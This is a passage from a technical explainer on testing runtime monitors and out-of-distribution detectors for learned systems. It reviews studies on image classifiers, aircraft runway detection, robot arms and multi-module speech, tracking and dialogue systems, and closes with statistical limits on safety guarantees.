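The reliability of these rates also depends on how many tests the engineers run. If a check detects the same fault in 20 out of 20 independent tests, they can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than 14% of such faults. Twenty runs from nearly the same position in the same light provide even less evidence.

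### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Many published tests of OOD scores instead report the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one. It is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* curve, which plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger an alarm against the share of familiar inputs that do, at every alarm level.

The AUROC covers all alarm thresholds, including many that cause too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose one score follows a Gaussian distribution for both familiar and unfamiliar messages, with the same spread but different means. A second score ranks 90% of unfamiliar messages above every familiar one but can't distinguish the other 10% from familiar messages. Both can have an AUROC of 0.95. If engineers allow false alarms on 1% of familiar messages, the first score detects 50% of unfamiliar messages and the second detects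 90%. If they allow false alarms on one in 10,000 familiar messages, the first detects 8% and the second still detects 90%.

The result also depends on the unfamiliar data that the researchers choose. A score that separates photographs of runways from photographs of animals may do badly on runways in the rain, which are closer to the training images and much more likely to occur. The AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes, because it treats each input separately.

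The usual AUROC measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but unfamiliar inputs may not be the ones that cause errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating AUROC between wrong and correct predictions, or between failed and successful runs. Farid and colleagues did this with harmful prediction errors. The alarm threshold and warning time still need separate tests.

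### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it removes. The paper calls an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Retraining the model can therefore change which inputs are out-of-model-scope, even if the data stay the same. Familiarity is hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues made photographs brighter, one classifier's accuracy fell by about 13% at the second brightness level but stayed above 80%. Engineers have no objective way to decide whether those images are out-of-distribution, but they can count the errors if they have the correct labels.

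To test how much the distinction matters, they used three collections of small images and two types of neural network. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar data: three with new kinds of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with *adversarial* changes, which an attacker designs to cause errors. Testing both types of network on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

The main experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image to reject all images from the unfamiliar sets and accept all the others. In the 18 scenarios with new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed more in the scenarios with image changes and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled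 correctly.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends strongly on the proportion of unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector misses about 5% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, which might be more realistic in normal operation, it misses 83%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the results differed depending on whether they counted errors or unfamiliar images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training data and rejects anything that falls outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but showed no such advantage on unfamiliar images. For the other five monitors, they set the alarm level that gave the best results on the test data. An engineer couldn't do this in advance,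 so these five might perform worse in use.

Engineers can help a monitor catch slightly more errors, without changing the model, by fitting it only to training examples the model gets right. They usually fit it to all the training data. For one classifier, the examples it got wrong were only 127 of 50,000 images, but they were often outliers that made the monitor's boxes much larger. When Guérin and colleagues removed such examples before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were correct stayed at about 68%.

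### Monitoring a landing aircraft

The landing study by Dario and colleagues tests three types of monitor on the same runway-finding network. The first checks the operating conditions, here whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted approach. The second is the OOD monitor described earlier, which measures four simple properties of the image, such as its brightness. The third checks the network's internal features for signs of an error, using boxes fitted only to correct detections.

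The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from the published results.

| Monitors | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
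| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and internal features | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the wrong images, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones. Of the images that all three monitors accepted, 17.7% were wrong (last column), compared with 20.2% of all images. Most of the reduction in wrong images came from rejecting so many images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left wrong images equal to 12.0% of the original set, instead of 10.5%.

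The monitors' separate gains nearly add up, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors complement each other. This is weak evidence, because the gains from monitors that rejected images at random would nearly add up too. The operating-conditions monitor is also justified because engineers never intended the system to work outside the permitted approach. Dario and colleagues state that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

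The test treated each image separately, so it doesn't show how long the aircraft would have been without a usable position. The same average rejection rate could come from rejecting every third image, which would cause short gaps, or from rejecting a whole minute of images, which might force the pilot to abandon the landing.

### Why unfamiliar data still belong in the tests

Engineers can only count errors on data they have, and they may have no data from a shift that hasn't happened yet. A monitor trained on past errors may miss new kinds of errors, whereas an OOD monitor can flag an unusual image before anyone knows how the model will respond to it.

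A second experiment by Dario and colleagues supports this argument. They added five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three levels, and compared the OOD monitor with the monitor that uses internal features. The table shows some results as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | OOD: wrong accepted | OOD: correct rejected | Internal features: wrong accepted | Internal features: correct rejected |
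|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |

With strong noise or brightness, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. That is sensible if the network is wrong on most images and the aircraft can safely abandon the landing. Rejection was more wasteful in heavy fog, because the network was still right about 71% of the time.

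The monitor that used internal features accepted most of the wrong images in every row of the table. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network it checks, so a corruption that disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. Another possible reason is that the monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it may have nothing to examine if noise prevents the network from detecting one.

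Both monitors missed about 85% of the errors under moderate frosted blur. If engineers had tested the OOD monitor only on noise and brightness, they would have expected it to catch nearly all errors. This is why engineers should hold out whole types of shift.

These results fit Guérin and colleagues' own recommendation to include unfamiliar data in the tests but count the model's errors. Detecting an image then counts as a success only if the model would have got it wrong. By this measure, an OOD monitor will look worse when the model handles a shift well than when it handles it badly.

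### Combining both kinds of detection on a robot

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, use OOD detection and failure detection together for robot arms that can ask a person for help. Their system learns a model of how the scene changes after each action. While the robot works, the system uses this model to imagine 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and checks them in two ways:

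1. It measures the distance from the imagined states to the nearest states in human demonstrations. If the average distance is too large, it asks for help.
2. If the states look familiar, a classifier estimates whether they will lead to failure. To avoid brief false alarms, the system asks for help only if it has predicted failure in at least five of the last ten steps.

The classifier needs examples of failure, but letting a robot fail can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues therefore train it on the moments just before a person intervened. It learns what people consider risky, which may differ from what would have led to failure.

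After three rounds of operation and retraining, the robots completed 83% to 100% of attempts at four tasks, two in simulation and two in the real world. The best competing method tested on each task completed 58% to 88%. These rates include attempts completed with human help, and people intervened a similar number of times for each method.

Liu and colleagues describe the two kinds of detection as complementary, because one catches unfamiliar states and the other catches familiar states that tend to lead to failure. The success rates are consistent with this, but they cover the complete system and don't show how much each part contributed. Engineers could measure that by running the same tasks with each part switched off in turn.

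A separate test compared the timing of the alarms with failures that people had labelled. The overlap was between 0.21 and 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for the competing methods. Even the best detector's alarms therefore often didn't match the times when people judged the robot to be failing, although the alarms led to a high success rate.

### Four systems with several modules

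The evidence above mostly concerns a single network. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, instead measured OOD scores and errors inside four systems with several modules:

- a driving system in which three networks each estimate a steering angle and the system uses the average
- a tracking system in which one module detects objects in a video and another follows them from frame to frame
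- a speech recogniser in which one module processes the sound and another turns the result into text
- a dialogue system with four modules in a chain, which interpret the user's message, update a record of the conversation, choose a response and put it into words.

The researchers corrupted the inputs of each system in five ways, each at three levels. They added noise, blur or snow to images, changed the speed or pitch of recordings, and introduced spelling mistakes into text. The experiments took more than 5,000 GPU hours.

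All four systems were vulnerable. One version of the dialogue system completed 70.5% of its tasks with clean text and 3.2% when many words had two letters swapped. One version of the speech recogniser made 3.5 errors per 100 words on clean recordings and 89.6 with strong background noise. Another version made 21.2 errors on clean recordings but only 24.3 with the same noise, so a test on clean data would have favoured the version that failed in noise.

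Redundancy helped less than it could have. With strong motion blur, the driving system's average steering error was 0.143, compared with 0.104 for the best of its three networks. The blur affected the other two networks more, which made the average worse. With a good check, the system could have ignored those two networks.

### Where the OOD scores worked

Wang and colleagues computed two OOD scores, the Mahalanobis distance and a kernel density estimate, from each learned module's features just before its output. They then measured how often a corrupted input scored higher than its clean original, so 0.5 means the score can't detect the corruption. The table shows the range over the five kinds of corruption at the mildest level. For speech, the range also covers four versions of the system.

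| System and score | First module | Later module |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, Mahalanobis | 0.30–0.85 | 0.45–0.93 |
| Tracking, kernel density | 1.00 | 0.06–0.49 |
| Dialogue, Mahalanobis | 0.55–0.98 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Dialogue, kernel density | 0.60–0.98 | 0.80–0.89 |
| Speech, Mahalanobis | 0.47–1.00 | 0.36–0.79 |
| Speech, kernel density | 0.49–1.00 | 1.00 |

The results suggest that a score can work well on one module and fail on the next, so engineers have to test it at each interface. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the scores work better on the first module, probably because it receives the corrupted data directly. The results fit this conclusion for the Mahalanobis distance in speech and dialogue, and for the kernel density estimate in tracking, but not for the kernel density estimate in speech, which separated mildly corrupted recordings from clean ones at least as well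 on the second module in all four versions.

Comparing each input with its own clean original is also easier than a monitor's task, because a monitor doesn't have the original. Suppose clean recordings have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and noise adds 1 to each. Every noisy recording then scores higher than its original, so the paired comparison gives a perfect result of 1.00. Comparing noisy recordings with other clean ones, as a monitor must, gives an AUROC of only 0.51.

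The inputs scored as most unusual also differed between the two modules, so a check at one interface is no substitute for a check at another. For each score and corruption, Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of inputs that scored highest on each module and counted how many were on both lists. The overlap was at most 11.5% (3 of 26 cases) in either the speech or the tracking system, and it was often zero. Two random lists would overlap by 1% on average.

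Uncertainty estimates had a different weakness. The researchers ran each module ten times with dropout and used the variation in its outputs to measure uncertainty. In severe noise, one version of the tracker often tracked nothing. Its ten empty outputs matched, so the measured uncertainty fell as the tracking got worse. Comparing the ten outputs with the module's normal output, produced without dropout, worked better.

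### Which scores followed the errors

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the scores were related to errors in the speech recogniser's final text. They used *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The first module's scores were mostly poor guides to the final errors, even though its Mahalanobis distance detected corrupted sound almost perfectly in three of the four versions of the system. The second module's uncertainty was a better guide, with a tau of 0.27 to 0.63 in one version, compared with −0.09 to 0.13 for the first module. This makes sense because the second module may correct or ignore a disturbance in its input.

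In the same version, one score detected a shift but not the errors it caused. The kernel density estimate on the second module separated every kind of mildly corrupted sound from clean recordings almost perfectly. But its tau with the final errors was between −0.04 and 0.09, so the recordings with the highest scores were hardly more likely to contain errors than the rest.

For three of the four versions, the second module's uncertainty also followed the errors less closely when the recording was played at double speed, one of the worst conditions, than at 1.5 times normal speed. A test with only moderate shifts would have overestimated how well the check works when the system is close to failing completely.

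### Rejecting the riskiest cases

The last experiment measured how much the speech recogniser improved when it rejected the riskiest 1% of recordings. Wang and colleagues chose which recordings to reject by uncertainty alone, by OOD score alone, by taking half from each ranking in either order, and by taking those that ranked high on both. The last method usually worked best, and in one case it reduced the error rate by 38%.

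Removing 1% of the recordings could reduce errors this much only if those recordings contained a very large share of the errors. If they were of ordinary length, they had about eight errors per spoken word, which is possible because the measure also counts words that the speech recogniser adds. A few recordings probably made it produce long stretches of meaningless text. The same version of the recogniser made at least 20% fewer errors in nine of its 15 tests with corrupted sound. For the other three versions, the largest reductions were 12%, 5% and 4%.

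The gain also tended to shrink as the corruption got worse. Once most recordings contain errors, rejecting 1% of them can't help much. The system would need to detect that the whole stream has changed and switch to a fallback.

All the shifts in these experiments began at the sensor or in the user's text. No experiment included a frozen message, a new version of an upstream module, or a module that misread another's output. The results show how a disturbance at the input spreads through a chain of modules, but not whether a check would catch a fault that begins inside the chain. Finding that out requires the injection and replacement tests described earlier.

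### What no test can establish

Some faults are impossible to detect from the messages alone. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal messages and $Q$ the distribution of faulty ones, and suppose a check raises an alarm for every message in a set $A$. Its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its miss rate is $1-Q(A)$, so

$$P(A) + 1 - Q(A) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is again the total variation distance, here the largest possible value of $Q(A)-P(A)$. If the distributions overlap, no amount of training data can bring both error rates to zero.

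Suppose the position estimate normally has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m, and a fault shifts the whole distribution by 2 m. The total variation distance between the normal and faulty distributions is 0.38, so the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 62%. With 1% false alarms, even the best check on a single position estimate misses 91% of the faulty ones. Once steering has brought the estimates back to zero, the two distributions are the same, and no check on them can do better than chance. Using more messages or a second sensor can help because the added information may make $P$ and $Q$ easier to separate.

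This calculation assumes that engineers know $Q$, and usually they don't. If a check accepts any messages, some fault could produce only those messages. The plausible but wrong report of zero and zero is an example. A detector trained only on normal data therefore can't be guaranteed to work for every possible shift, and any guarantee has to state which faults or distributions it covers.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, reach a similar position for learned systems with monitors. They consider a guarantee that failures never happen infeasible, because the environment is too uncertain. They propose a statistical guarantee instead:

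$$\Pr[\,\text{err} \le \epsilon\,] > 1 - \delta,$$

where err is the probability of an error in operation. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, engineers would have at least 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 1%.

One proposed monitor groups past inputs by their features, draws a box around each group and marks the box as good or bad according to whether the model was right on those inputs. The system accepts a new input that falls in a good box and rejects one that falls in a bad box. The number of examples in a box limits what engineers can claim about its error rate. If a good box contains 1,000 independent examples and the model got 1% of them wrong, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate at 4.9% or less, with 95% confidence. With ten examples, the bound is 39 percentage points above the observed rate, which makes it almost useless.

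A second calculation estimates how often new inputs will fall inside a box whose type is known. Bensalem and colleagues have not yet combined the two results into a guarantee for the whole monitored model, which they leave to future work. They also point out that a monitor can make a model safe by rejecting every input, so a guarantee about errors has to come with a figure for availability.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest using a module's overall error rate only when its failures are unrelated to those of other modules. Otherwise, the analysis has to consider how reliable the module is on the particular input. In a chain of modules that all depend on the same camera, failures are probably related.

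Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the complete system, but they need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in at most one run in 10,000. The runs must also come from the same distribution as real operation. If that distribution changes or engineers update one of the modules, the result no longer applies.

### What a safety claim must show

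Engineers who claim that interface checks make a system safe should be able to show:

- what counts as a system failure, and in which conditions and with which versions of the modules the claim applies
- which faults they tested at each interface, how large the faults were, and where the replayed errors came from
- how many system failures the checks missed, counting late alarms as misses
- how often the warning time was shorter than the fallback needs, and how often the fallback then worked or caused harm
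- how many false alarms occurred in long periods of normal operation, and how much service they cost
- the results for each type of shift separately, including types that played no part in choosing the scores or alarm levels
- how many independent tests support each figure, and the highest failure rate still consistent with the results
- how they allowed for faults that affect a module, its check and its fallback at the same time
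- which faults the checks can't detect, and what else protects the system from them
- which changes to the modules, sensors or environment would require new tests.
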